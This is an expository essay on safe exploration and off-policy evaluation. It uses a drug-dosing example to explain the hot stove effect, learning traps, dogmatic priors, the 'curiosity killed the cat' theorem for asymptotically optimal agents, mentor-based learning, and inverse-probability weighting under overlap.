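# Correcting Beliefs About Dangerous Actions Without Trying Them

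## Why a belief about an avoided action can stay wrong

People, animals and machines that learn from experience learn mainly about the things they do. If they avoid an action because they wrongly think it is dangerous, they get no results from it that would correct them. The usual fix is to try the action occasionally. But when a trial could kill a patient or crash a vehicle, trying it may be worse than the mistake, and the learner has to find out about the action some other way or decide without finding out.

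### A dosing example, and some terms

Suppose a clinic uses software to choose the dose of a drug. The software has given 10, 20 and 30 mg to many patients, and serious harm followed in 1%, 2% and 4% of them respectively. The clinic tolerates serious harm in up to 5% of patients. Its doctors suspect that 50 mg would help some people whom 30 mg does not, but the software has never given that dose, so nobody knows how often it does harm. The rate has doubled with each 10 mg increase, and if it keeps doubling it will reach 16% at 50 mg. The records fit equally well with the rate levelling off, in which case it might still be 4% at 50 mg, which the clinic would accept.

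The software is a learner, which means it chooses an action, observes what follows and adjusts its later choices. Each dose is an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "30 mg for adults with healthy kidneys, 10 mg for everyone else" is a policy, and so is choosing between the two doses by coin toss. A reward is a number that scores a result, where higher is better, and regret is the reward lost compared with a stated reference policy. Exploration means taking an action that does not currently look best in order to learn about it. A belief about an action is the estimate the learner acts on.

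*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defines a catastrophe as an outcome that later good performance cannot make up for. Its standard example is a self-driving car crash. A trap is a state from which good outcomes can no longer be reached, or the action that leads there. Serious harm to a patient is a catastrophe in this sense. The clinic still tolerates it in one patient out of twenty, because medicine accepts small chances of irreparable harm for the sake of a benefit. But nobody knows whether the chance of serious harm at 50 mg is small.

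### False alarms and false assurances

The software can be wrong about 50 mg in two ways. One is a false alarm, the mistaken belief that a safe action is dangerous. Suppose the true rate of harm is 4% and the software estimates 16%. The software never gives the dose, so after ten thousand more patients it still has no patients on 50 mg and its estimate hasn't changed. Some people go without a dose that would have helped them, but their records look like those of any other patient on 30 mg.

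If the numbers are reversed, so that the true rate is 16% and the software estimates 4%, the error is a false assurance. The software gives the dose, and the clinic discovers the error because patients are injured. Even a cautious trial has this problem, because one patient's outcome is very little evidence about a rate. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the clinic would have to treat 59 patients in a row without harming any of them (0.95^59 is just under 0.05). At a true rate of 16%, treating 59 patients would seriously harm about nine of them.

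Milder versions of both errors are familiar from ordinary choices. Puranam, Stieglitz and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Organizations*, describe a diner choosing between two restaurants, one that serves a good meal three times in four and one that does so half the time. If two of four meals at the better restaurant were good, and four of six at the worse one, the worse restaurant has the higher average, and a diner who always follows the averages goes there. This mistake tends to correct itself, because the worse restaurant's average drifts down towards a half and eventually falls below the better one's, and the diner then switches back. A mistaken belief that an action is catastrophic doesn't correct itself this way, because the learner would return to the action only if the safe alternatives looked worse than a disaster.

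### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner cannot safely ignore an untried action, because it may lead to Heaven, but trying it risks low reward forever.

A cleverer learning method does not help. Imagine two worlds that differ only in which action leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. The learner has no observations before its first choice, so any method picks the left-hand action with the same probability $p$ in both worlds. It therefore goes to Hell with probability $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, and the learner cannot choose again. If the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, then in at least one of the two worlds the learner's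 expected regret after $T$ steps is at least $T/2$, however large $T$ becomes.

Some theorists define regret by comparing the learner with the reference policy only in the situations the learner reaches, which can make the regret vanish. Plaut and colleagues point out that this definition counts a learner already in Hell as a success, because all its actions are equally bad and so any of them is a best one. They instead compare total rewards from the same starting point, so that the regret includes the losses that follow a ruinous first move.

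The proof of this problem assumes a learner with no information at all, but real learners usually have some. The clinic has never given 50 mg, but it has given the same drug at 30 mg, and it may have reason to think that the rate of harm cannot jump from 4% to 90% between those doses. That reason is an assumption about the world, and it cannot come from the clinic's records at 50 mg, because there are none. Any method that is claimed to learn safely needs an assumption of this kind. Plaut and colleagues sort earlier work by whether it assumes that every error is recoverable, that the learner starts with enough knowledge to stay safe, or that the learner can ask for help.

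### The hot stove effect

The asymmetry that lets false alarms persist also appears in ordinary learning, where nothing worse than a poor payoff is at stake. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that learners who repeat what has gone well become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and particularly against risky and novel ones. They named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and never again sat on any stove lid, even a cold one.

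In their model, a single learner repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives a payoff of 10. The other gives a random payoff from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, so the two are equally good on average. The learner starts out equally likely to choose either. It compares each payoff with an aspiration level, which starts at 10 and moves halfway towards every payoff received. The speed of learning is 0.4, so a payoff above the aspiration level moves the probability of repeating that choice 40% of the way to 1, and a payoff below it moves the probability 40% of the way to 0.

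One unlucky draw is enough to see what happens. Suppose the risky option pays 0 on its first trial. The probability of choosing it falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the aspiration falls from 10 to 5. If the learner now takes the sure option, the usual 10 looks like a success against an aspiration of 5, and the probability of the risky choice drops again, to 0.18. Each further 10 multiplies it by 0.6 until the aspiration has crept back up to 10 and a payoff of 10 no longer counts as a success. By then, if the learner has kept to the sure option, its chance of taking the risky one is about 1 in 12,000 per round. (This takes an aspiration within 0.0001 of the payoff as equal to it.)

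Kim, Terlaak and Yu reran the model with these settings in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* (2023). Across 500 runs, no learner that relied only on its own experience went back to the risky option after settling on the sure one. When a disappointed learner could look at another learner's result, it went back in about 61 of 500 runs. Because the two options have the same mean, a learner stuck on the sure one loses nothing on average. The model shows that avoidance can set in and last without any dislike of risk.

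The model tracks a tendency to choose, which is not quite a belief. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, works with beliefs directly. A learner sees two payoffs from an option whose true average is 0 and whose standard deviation is 1. If their average is positive it takes ten more, and if negative, only one more. Then it averages everything it has seen. In general, with $k$ payoffs at first, $h$ more after a good start, $l$ more after a bad one, and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected final average is

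$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

which comes to −0.141 for the numbers above. About 59% of such learners end below zero. The arithmetic behind this is simple. A first average of +1 is diluted by ten new payoffs and shrinks, in expectation, to 1/6. A first average of −1 has only one new payoff to dilute it and shrinks to −2/3. Setting $l$ to zero, which is avoidance proper, raises the expected shortfall to 0.235, because a bad first impression then stays exactly as it was.

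Simple averaging causes only part of the error. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, which start from a prior (a probability distribution over how good the option might be) and weigh each new payoff correctly. Their beliefs are right on average. Yet when the prior and payoffs are both normally distributed, and a better first impression leads to a larger second sample, more than half of these learners end with a belief below the prior mean. This happens because most learners with a low first impression sample too little afterward to raise their beliefs, while some with a high first impression lower theirs after sampling more. The bias in plain averages fades as learners collect more payoffs, but it remains if they stop sampling.

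Evidence from people is more mixed. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) paid 42 students in Kyoto to choose between two unmarked buttons 400 times. One button always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, which averages 3.2. The students chose the better button 48% of the time, against 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, and eight chose it in fewer than 5% of trials. Fujikawa concludes that the effect is stronger than earlier work had suggested. That may be right, but the two experiments used different people, and people who simply dislike risk would also favour the sure 3 points. Perhaps better evidence is that experimenters who want to study something else remove the effect by showing participants what the other button would have paid.

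Denrell and March describe a different remedy. Slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the bias because it sends the learner back to options it would otherwise have dropped. They add that such a learner also stays longer with options that really are poor. With a bad restaurant, that means a few bad meals. Nobody would accept this drawback when the poor option is a catastrophe, which leaves the experimenters' remedy of providing information about the action that does not come from taking it.

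### Potential outcomes, identification and estimation

The amount the other button would have paid is an example of a potential outcome. Each patient likewise has a potential outcome under every dose, including the doses the patient doesn't receive. $Y(30)$ is the patient's result under 30 mg and $Y(50)$ is the result under 50 mg, with 1 for serious harm and 0 for none. The clinic only sees the result for the dose it gave. The rate of harm at 50 mg is the average of $Y(50)$ over all the patients, and it has a definite value even though the clinic has never observed $Y(50)$ for anyone. A false alarm is a belief that this rate is higher than it really is.

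A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind the clinic already collects, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it at one value. The harm rate at 30 mg is identified as long as the patients who got that dose resemble the patients in question, or differ from them only in ways the clinic has recorded and can allow for. The rate at 50 mg is not identified, because the hypothesis that harm keeps doubling and the hypothesis that it levels off predict the same results at 10, 20 and 30 mg. A million more patients at those doses would not distinguish the two hypotheses. The data lack overlap, the statistical condition that every action of interest had some chance of being taken in every relevant situation. Often a quantity is partially identified, meaning that the data and assumptions confine it to a range. For instance, if a higher dose never does less harm, the rate at 50 mg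 is at least 4%.

Estimation means using finite data to get close to an identified quantity. If the 4% at 30 mg came from four harmed patients in a hundred, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 10%, and the clinic could not be sure that even 30 mg is acceptable. Four hundred in ten thousand would narrow the interval to roughly 3.6% to 4.4%. Adding patients solves a problem of estimation, but it doesn't help with identification if they all get the same doses as before. A very precise figure for 30 mg can easily make the clinic feel better informed about 50 mg than it is.

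### Acting rightly without knowing why

A learner can also stop making a mistake without finding out what the action does. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor, either a person or a policy, what to do. The mentor only names an action. The learner never sees the payoff, which in this model is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. So it can come to act almost as safely as its mentor with no estimate of how dangerous any action is.

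In the clinic, the mentor might be a senior pharmacologist. If she answers "50 mg" for a certain kind of patient, the software can start giving that dose to similar patients. Its mistaken belief no longer keeps them from getting the dose, although it still hasn't learned how often the dose causes harm. This is enough for many purposes, but not for a hospital board that wants to know the risk before it approves the dose. And if the pharmacologist shares the software's mistaken belief that 50 mg harms 16% of patients, she will answer "30 mg" every time and 50 mg will stay untried.

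A belief can also improve without changing what the clinic should do. Suppose the clinic learns from another source that 50 mg harms 12% of patients, not 16%. Its policy should stay the same because both rates are far above 5%. To make the decision, the clinic only needs to know whether the true rate is above or below 5%, which can be much easier to find out than the rate itself.

Learning theory's usual guarantees of optimal behaviour depend on trying everything, for reasons that the clinic has to understand before it can do without them. It then has these steps open to it, none of which begins with giving a patient 50 mg on a guess:

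1. Check whether the existing data cover the action after all, in the situations that matter.
2. Look for safe actions whose results reveal what the dangerous one would do.
3. Use knowledge of what causes what, along with data from other places, to work out the effect.
4. Bound the harm if no method will pin it down.
5. Move towards the unknown action by steps that are each safe enough to take.
6. Ask a mentor.
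7. Learn from simulated or hypothetical outcomes, so far as the simulation deserves trust.
8. Decide what to do while some of the danger remains uncertain.

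## Why guarantees of optimal behaviour require trying everything

Suppose the clinic wants a guarantee that its software will eventually give the best dose, whatever the drug's true effects. 50 mg might seriously harm 16% of patients, or it might harm 1% and help people whom 30 mg does not. Software that never gives 50 mg collects the same records in both cases, so it makes the same choices, and in the second case it never gives the best dose. A guarantee that covers both cases therefore requires the software to give 50 mg. Trying it on a few patients is not enough, because bad luck can make a good dose look bad, and only further trials would reveal the mistake.

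The requirement to try everything usually does little harm. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that nearly all work on repeated decisions assumes a learner can recover from any error. Under that assumption, the learner can try everything and make up the losses later. The same requirement appears in theories that start from quite different ideas of a good learner, and it is a much bigger problem when an error can be permanent.

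### Testing whatever promises more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes learners with limited computing power, which may have to bet on a distant digit of π that they cannot calculate. In each round the learner picks one of a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what rewards the other options would have given, so the learner can check a claim about an option only by taking it.

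Such claims come from hypotheses. In each round a hypothesis recommends an option and attaches a number to it, which the theory calls its promise: the reward that the option is supposed to bring. A hypothesis outpromises the learner when its promise is higher than the learner's own estimate. A test set $M$ is a set of rounds in which the learner took the recommended option. With $r_t$ for the reward in round $t$ and $h_t$ for the promise, the hypothesis's record up to round $T$ is

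$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t).$$

A boundedly rational inductive agent is a learner that meets two conditions. First, it does not overestimate, meaning that in the long run its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards. Second, it covers every hypothesis in some chosen class. The learner covers a hypothesis if the hypothesis outpromises it in only finitely many rounds, or if the learner has a test set on which the hypothesis's record falls to minus infinity over the rounds in which the hypothesis outpromises the learner.

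Each test can lower a hypothesis's record by at most 1, because a promise is at most 1 and a reward is at least 0. The record can therefore fall without limit only if the tests never end, so the learner has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the learner expects. The class typically contains every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. For any option that is easy to identify, it therefore includes a hypothesis that always promises the maximum reward of 1 for that option. If a false alarm leads the learner to avoid the option, the learner still has to keep testing this hypothesis, so the false alarm can't last long.

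To show that such learners exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids its promise, or its balance if that is lower. The learner follows the highest bidder, whose account pays the bid and receives the reward. Each account also gets a small allowance, which adds up to infinity over time. A hypothesis that never won would eventually have a balance above 1 and could bid its full promise. If it still outpromised the learner after that, it would have to win.

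The clinic can use this to estimate how many patients the tests would harm. Suppose a patient scores 1 if they escape serious harm and 0 if they don't, so 30 mg scores 0.96 on average. One hypothesis recommends 50 mg for everyone and promises 0.99, but the true rate of harm at that dose is 16%. Each test then scores 0.84 on average, so the hypothesis loses an average of 0.15 per test. One allowance that the theory permits gives the first hypothesis on the list $1/n$ in round $n$, or about 9.8 in total over 10,000 patients. If the hypothesis always bids its full promise, this allowance covers about 65 tests, in which about ten patients come to serious harm. Every further tenfold increase in the number of patients allows about 15 more tests.

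Sixty-five patients in 10,000 hardly change the average reward, and the share of tests keeps shrinking. The tests are therefore harmless in this theory, but this depends on rewards lying between 0 and 1, which limits the loss in any round to 1. *Learning When Not to Learn* studies a model with no lower limit on rewards, in which the expected regret from a single action can be infinite.

The theory also judges each choice only by its reward in that round. Suppose taking an option gives a reward of 1 today but leaves only options with a reward of 0 from tomorrow on. A learner that takes it can still satisfy both conditions, with its estimates falling towards 0. *Musings on Exploration*, an essay on decision theory, raises the same objection to a related theory, which cannot represent an irreversible trap because it scores each round separately.

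### A prior that rules out experiments

A more careful learner would weigh what it might learn from a trial against the trial's possible downsides. The best-known ideal of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior over every environment that a computer could simulate, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards. No computer can run it exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting "automatically, or rather, implicitly". *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this implicit solution can be never to explore.

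Their proof starts from any computable policy $\pi$, such as "never give more than 30 mg", and any ordinary prior. Write $\xi$ for the average of all the environments, weighted by that prior. Now define one more environment, $\nu$. While the learner follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them. From the first departure onwards the reward is 0 forever. The new prior, which Leike and Hutter call dogmatic, mixes the two:

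$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

(The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. Only their ratio matters here.) After a history $h$ in which the learner has always obeyed $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives $\nu$ a weight of

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

because $\nu(h)=\xi(h)$ for every such history. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the weight is 0.990 at the start and still 0.990 after a million rounds. The learner has updated correctly every time, but nothing it saw was any more likely under one environment than under the other.

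On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst 0, a departure from $\pi$ is worth at most 0.0099, because it leads to hell with probability 0.990. Following $\pi$ is worth its expected value under the ordinary prior, and as long as that is more than 0.01, following $\pi$ is the only optimal action. A single departure that earned any reward would refute $\nu$, but the learner never considers this worth the risk.

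The loss can be large. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, a learner with the matching dogmatic prior will follow it forever and average 1/3 per round, while coin tosses would average 1/2. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately, so it can remain wrong only about the actions it doesn't take.

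Leike and Hutter themselves call this prior unnatural. *Musings on Exploration* adds that a law of nature which takes effect only when somebody performs one particular action is a complicated hypothesis, and so deserves a low prior probability. The hypothesis also persists only if no other observation could count against it. These points seem a good answer to the worry about an invented hell, but they help the clinic less, because "harm keeps doubling with every 10 mg" is a very simple hypothesis and nothing in the clinic's records counts against it.

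### Learning traps in economics

Economists have found that a rational learner can stay ignorant even when its prior contains no hell. They call this a learning trap. Nothing irreversible happens, and the learner could leave the trap at any time but has no reason to.

Suppose a shop owner knows that one of two demand curves is correct. The chance that a customer buys at price $p$ is $0.75-0.05p$ on the flat curve and $1.25-0.15p$ on the steep one. If she considers the curves equally likely and wants the most revenue from the next customer, she should charge 5. Both curves give a 50% chance of a sale at that price, so observing whether customers buy doesn't help her learn which curve is correct. She earns 2.50 per customer on average, but if the flat curve is correct, she could earn 2.81 by charging 7.50.

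She can fall into this even if she starts with a different belief. Suppose she gives the flat curve a probability of 60%. Her best price is then 5.28, where the chance of a sale is 48.6% on the flat curve and 45.8% on the steep one. A sale raises her belief to 61.4%, and a refusal lowers it to 58.7%. As her belief gets closer to 50%, her price gets closer to 5 and she learns less from each customer, so her belief can approach 50% but never cross it. It eventually settles at either 50% or 100%. A Bayesian's present belief equals the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, so starting at 60% means she has an 80% chance of settling at 50% and never learning which curve is right.

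Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, prove a general version of this result. They trace the subject in economics back to Michael Rothschild in 1974. Near the critical belief, the learner experiments so little that its beliefs can't move far away, though they may move much closer. The shop owner thinks only about the next customer, but Loertscher and McLennan show that the trap can persist even when the learner cares about the future and so has a reason to pay for information now. Their result covers only learners who give the future a small weight.

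The shop owner could soon learn which curve is right, at little cost, by charging a few dozen customers 7.50. About 37% would buy if the flat curve is right, and about 12% if the steep one is. The clinic could also get its answer by giving a few dozen patients 50 mg, but some of them might die.

### Curiosity and the cat

AIXI would learn what it is missing if it explored more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as though it were the true one. Leike and Hutter mention another method, BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn enough. They warn that BayesExp has to take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt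 and Hutter (2020) proved that any agent guaranteed to eventually behave optimally faces this danger, whatever its method of exploration.

The guarantee in question is asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, had defined. Let $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ be the discounted future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, and let $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could expect from there. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

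$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality asks only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Both versions start the comparison from wherever the learner has ended up, which is the practice that Plaut and colleagues object to. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged the problem, and thought it probably unavoidable for learners in environments with irreversible changes.

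Cohen and colleagues need one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven: the value of the learner's future never approaches 1. Without it, a learner that was sure of near-perfect rewards forever could stop exploring, because it would have nothing left to gain. Under this assumption, the paper's "Try Everything" lemma shows that a strongly asymptotically optimal learner will follow every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often in each recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up.

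To prove it, suppose that the learner gives 50 mg exactly seven times and then never again. Imagine a second world that matches the real one, except that the eighth dose of 50 mg brings perfect rewards forever. A computer could simulate this world, so the guarantee has to cover it, as it covers every computable environment, however unlikely. The learner never gives the eighth dose, so it behaves the same in both worlds. In the second world, one more dose would always bring perfect rewards, but the value of what the learner actually does stays below 1. This gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any other number in place of seven.

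The theorem about the cat follows from the lemma. An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable course of action would cause the event within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability $\delta>0$. By the lemma, the learner takes that course infinitely often. The chance that the event has not happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\delta)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. So with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

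If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because for a person or an autopilot it would mean losing many ordinary abilities. They point out that, as staff at mental hospitals know, even a pen gives a patient the capacity to destroy himself. The word would make little sense for a chess program, which has no way to destroy itself.

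Inaccessibility can also protect people. If the event is "the software kills a hundred patients with 50 mg", the clinic can make it inaccessible by removing the 50 mg tablets from the pharmacy. The software can then no longer kill patients this way. The theorem therefore leaves open that disaster can be avoided, but it shows that an asymptotically optimal learner will not hold back of its own accord. If the learner stays safe, something else must have removed the dangerous option.

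The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal learners, for which the event either happens or stops being accessible with any regular frequency. Theorists already knew that learners with good regret guarantees fall into traps if the environment contains any. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, but a learner that meets it still isn't safe. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something wonderful.

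### How long a curious learner survives

The theorem does not determine when the disaster occurs, and the timing matters a great deal. If each trial of some action carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, a learner survives 100 trials with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Its chance of survival is about 50% over 69 trials and about 5% over 300.

Averages can hide this. Suppose each trial also raises a surviving learner's rewards by 2%. Averaged over a large group that includes the ruined learners, rewards grow by a factor of $0.99\times1.02=1.0098$ per trial. After 100 trials the average has grown to more than two and a half times its starting value, but 63% of the group have nothing. After 1,000 trials it is about 17,000 times its starting value, and only about one learner in 23,000 survives. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) discuss the general problem in *Ergodicity in reinforcement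 learning*. They argue that the usual aim of maximising expected reward is a poor guide for an individual learner when the average over many runs differs from what happens in one long run.

A natural response is to explore less and less, for example by trying the risky action in round $t$ with probability $1/t$. The expected number of trials is then $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, which grows without limit. Because the rounds are independent, the learner almost surely makes infinitely many trials, so ruin is certain eventually, though it may take a long time. If each trial carries a 1% chance of ruin, the learner makes only about 14 trials on average in the first million rounds and survives them with a probability of 87%. Its chance of survival does not fall to a half until around round $10^{30}$. If each trial carries a 50% chance of ruin, fewer than 1% of learners survive 10,000 rounds.

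If the probability is $1/t^2$, the expected number of trials over all time is finite ($\pi^2/6$, or about 1.6), and the learner has a 98% chance of never being ruined. But it learns almost nothing. It always makes a trial in the first round, and half of all such learners never make another, whereas the clinic would need 59 patients.

| Chance of a trial in round $t$ | Expected trials, all rounds | Survives forever, at 1% risk per trial |
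|---|---|---|
| constant | infinite | 0% |
| $1/t$ | infinite | 0% |
| $1/t^2$ | about 1.6 | about 98% |

No other schedule avoids the dilemma while the risk per trial stays the same. If the expected number of trials is infinite, the learner is eventually ruined, and if it is finite, the learner may stop before it knows enough. Even exploring with probability $1/t$ in round $t$ can be too little. Cohen and colleagues point out that some features of an environment may be observable only at rare moments. If those moments are rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of trials that coincide with one is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$. The learner can survive infinitely many trials only if later trials are safer than earlier ones. With a risk of 1% on the first trial, a quarter of that on the second, a ninth on the third and so on, it could make infinitely many trials and still have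 a 98% chance of surviving. But it would need some way to know that the risk was falling.

Newer theory still relies on endless exploration. Kim and Lee (2026) prove in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that a learner which predicts its own future rewards, without building a model of the world, comes within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of asymptotic optimality. To do so, it chooses a completely random action at a fixed rate forever. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, which makes a reward one step later count for 90% as much, their theorem allows a rate of up to 0.001. If one of ten available actions is always fatal, a learner exploring at that rate picks it at random about once in 10,000 rounds and has an even chance of being dead by about round 6,900. The theorem still holds if the learner dies, because no policy could do better from that position.

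### When no learner can succeed

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning with traps, says that a prior that contains traps is in general not learnable. A prior is learnable if some algorithm's regret per step, averaged over the environments in the prior, goes to zero as the learner gives more and more weight to the distant future. Regret is measured against a policy that knows the true environment from the start. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the simplest case, every algorithm's average regret stays at 1/2 per step if the two worlds are equally likely.

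In such cases, she argues, the natural requirement is Bayes-optimality, meaning that the learner should do as well as possible on average, given its initial beliefs. This is always possible in principle, because the learner only has to take the best available gamble, whether or not it succeeds.

A comment on *Musings on Exploration* shows how much a learner's regret depends on the standard of comparison. Suppose that action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If these probabilities are part of how the world works, A is the best action, and a learner that takes it has no regret. Now suppose instead that each action's outcome is already fixed, the two outcomes are independent, and the probabilities only express the learner's uncertainty. A policy that knew the outcomes would reach heaven whenever either action led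 there, which is 85% of the time. Taking A is as sensible as before and still leads to heaven 70% of the time, but the learner now has an average regret of 0.15 per step for the rest of its life.

A Bayes-optimal learner can also stop experimenting for good reasons. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always pays 1/2. A second action has a prior probability of one half of paying 0 forever; otherwise, it pays 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that tries the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the second action still pays nothing in round 100, the probability that it will never pay rises to about 99%. Another trial is then worth at most 0.46, so the learner should stop trying it. If the action does start paying later, the learner will never find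 out. Given what exploration does to asymptotically optimal learners, Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

Bayes-optimality has two serious drawbacks. First, it is hard to compute. Kosoy notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the numbers of states and hypotheses grow. Even deciding whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard. Second, a learner with a dogmatic prior is also Bayes-optimal. Bayes-optimality is judged relative to the learner's starting beliefs, so it cannot help a clinic that suspects those beliefs are the problem.

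So neither standard suits the clinic. An asymptotically optimal learner would correct a false alarm about 50 mg, but only by giving patients the dose again and again. A Bayes-optimal learner might never correct it, though it would spare patients the dose. In each of the proofs, the learner starts with only a prior and learns everything else from its own actions. Mentee, a learner that Cohen and colleagues designed in response to their own theorem, instead leaves exploration to a mentor, and Kosoy has proved a similar result about learners that delegate. The statisticians' condition of overlap is also less demanding than endless exploration, because the learner need not have taken the action itself. For example, another hospital's records may well include a dose that the clinic's software has never given.

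## Checking whether the data cover the action

Suppose the clinic finds a hospital that already gives 50 mg. Of the hospital's last 10,000 patients, 4,200 got that dose and 156 of those (3.7%) were seriously harmed, which is below the clinic's limit of 5%. But the hospital's doctors chose mostly patients with healthy kidneys for the 50 mg dose, and the clinic wants to know how often it would harm patients in general. The clinic can correct for the doctors' choices only if the records meet two conditions, unconfoundedness and overlap.

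### The two conditions

The variable $X$ is what the records contain about a patient before treatment, $A$ is the dose, and $Y$ is the result, where $Y=1$ means serious harm. The logging policy $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, which produced the records, gives the probability that a patient with record $x$ got dose $a$. The target policy $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the one whose results the clinic wants to know, here "50 mg for everyone".

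Unconfoundedness means that $Y(a)$ is independent of $A$ given $X$. Among patients with the same record, those who got 50 mg must be just as vulnerable to it as those who didn't. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (Dawid and Constantinou, 2013) describes how this fails when a doctor considers something nobody writes down, such as an allergy. If the hospital's doctors gave 50 mg only to patients who looked robust, the records would make the dose look safer than it is.

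Overlap means that $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$ wherever $\pi(a\mid x)>0$, for every record $x$ that occurs among the patients in question. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, call this weak overlap. Under strong overlap, every action has a positive probability, so the same data can be used to evaluate any target policy.

The clinic can't test unconfoundedness with the records alone, because the missing information isn't in them. Overlap is testable in principle, as *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) points out, but researchers often don't test it. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 never mentioned the overlap assumption and only 20 reported a check.

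### Weighting, and where it divides by zero

Let $\mu(a,x)$ be the rate of harm at dose $a$ among patients with record $x$. Under the target policy, the overall rate of harm is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(a,x).$$

If unconfoundedness holds, $\mu(a,x)$ equals the rate among the patients with record $x$ who actually got dose $a$. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ turns the sum into an average over the records:

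$$V(\pi)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mu(a,x)=E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(A\mid X)}{\pi_0(A\mid X)}\,Y\right].$$

This is inverse-probability weighting. Each patient counts more heavily the less likely they were to get the dose they got.

Suppose 8,000 of the hospital's patients had healthy kidneys. Half of them got 50 mg, and it harmed 120 (3%). Of the 2,000 with weak kidneys, a tenth got 50 mg, and it harmed 36 (18%). To estimate the harm if all 10,000 had got 50 mg, count each harmed patient with healthy kidneys as two and each one with weak kidneys as ten. The total is 240 + 360 = 600, or 6%, so the clinic should not give 50 mg to everyone.

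If the doctors had never given 50 mg to patients with weak kidneys, the weight for those patients would be 1/0. But no patient in the records would need that weight, so a computer would never calculate it or report an error. It would add up the 240 and give a harm rate of 2.4%, as if 50 mg could not harm anyone with weak kidneys. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the method in effect gives a score of zero to every action the data don't cover.

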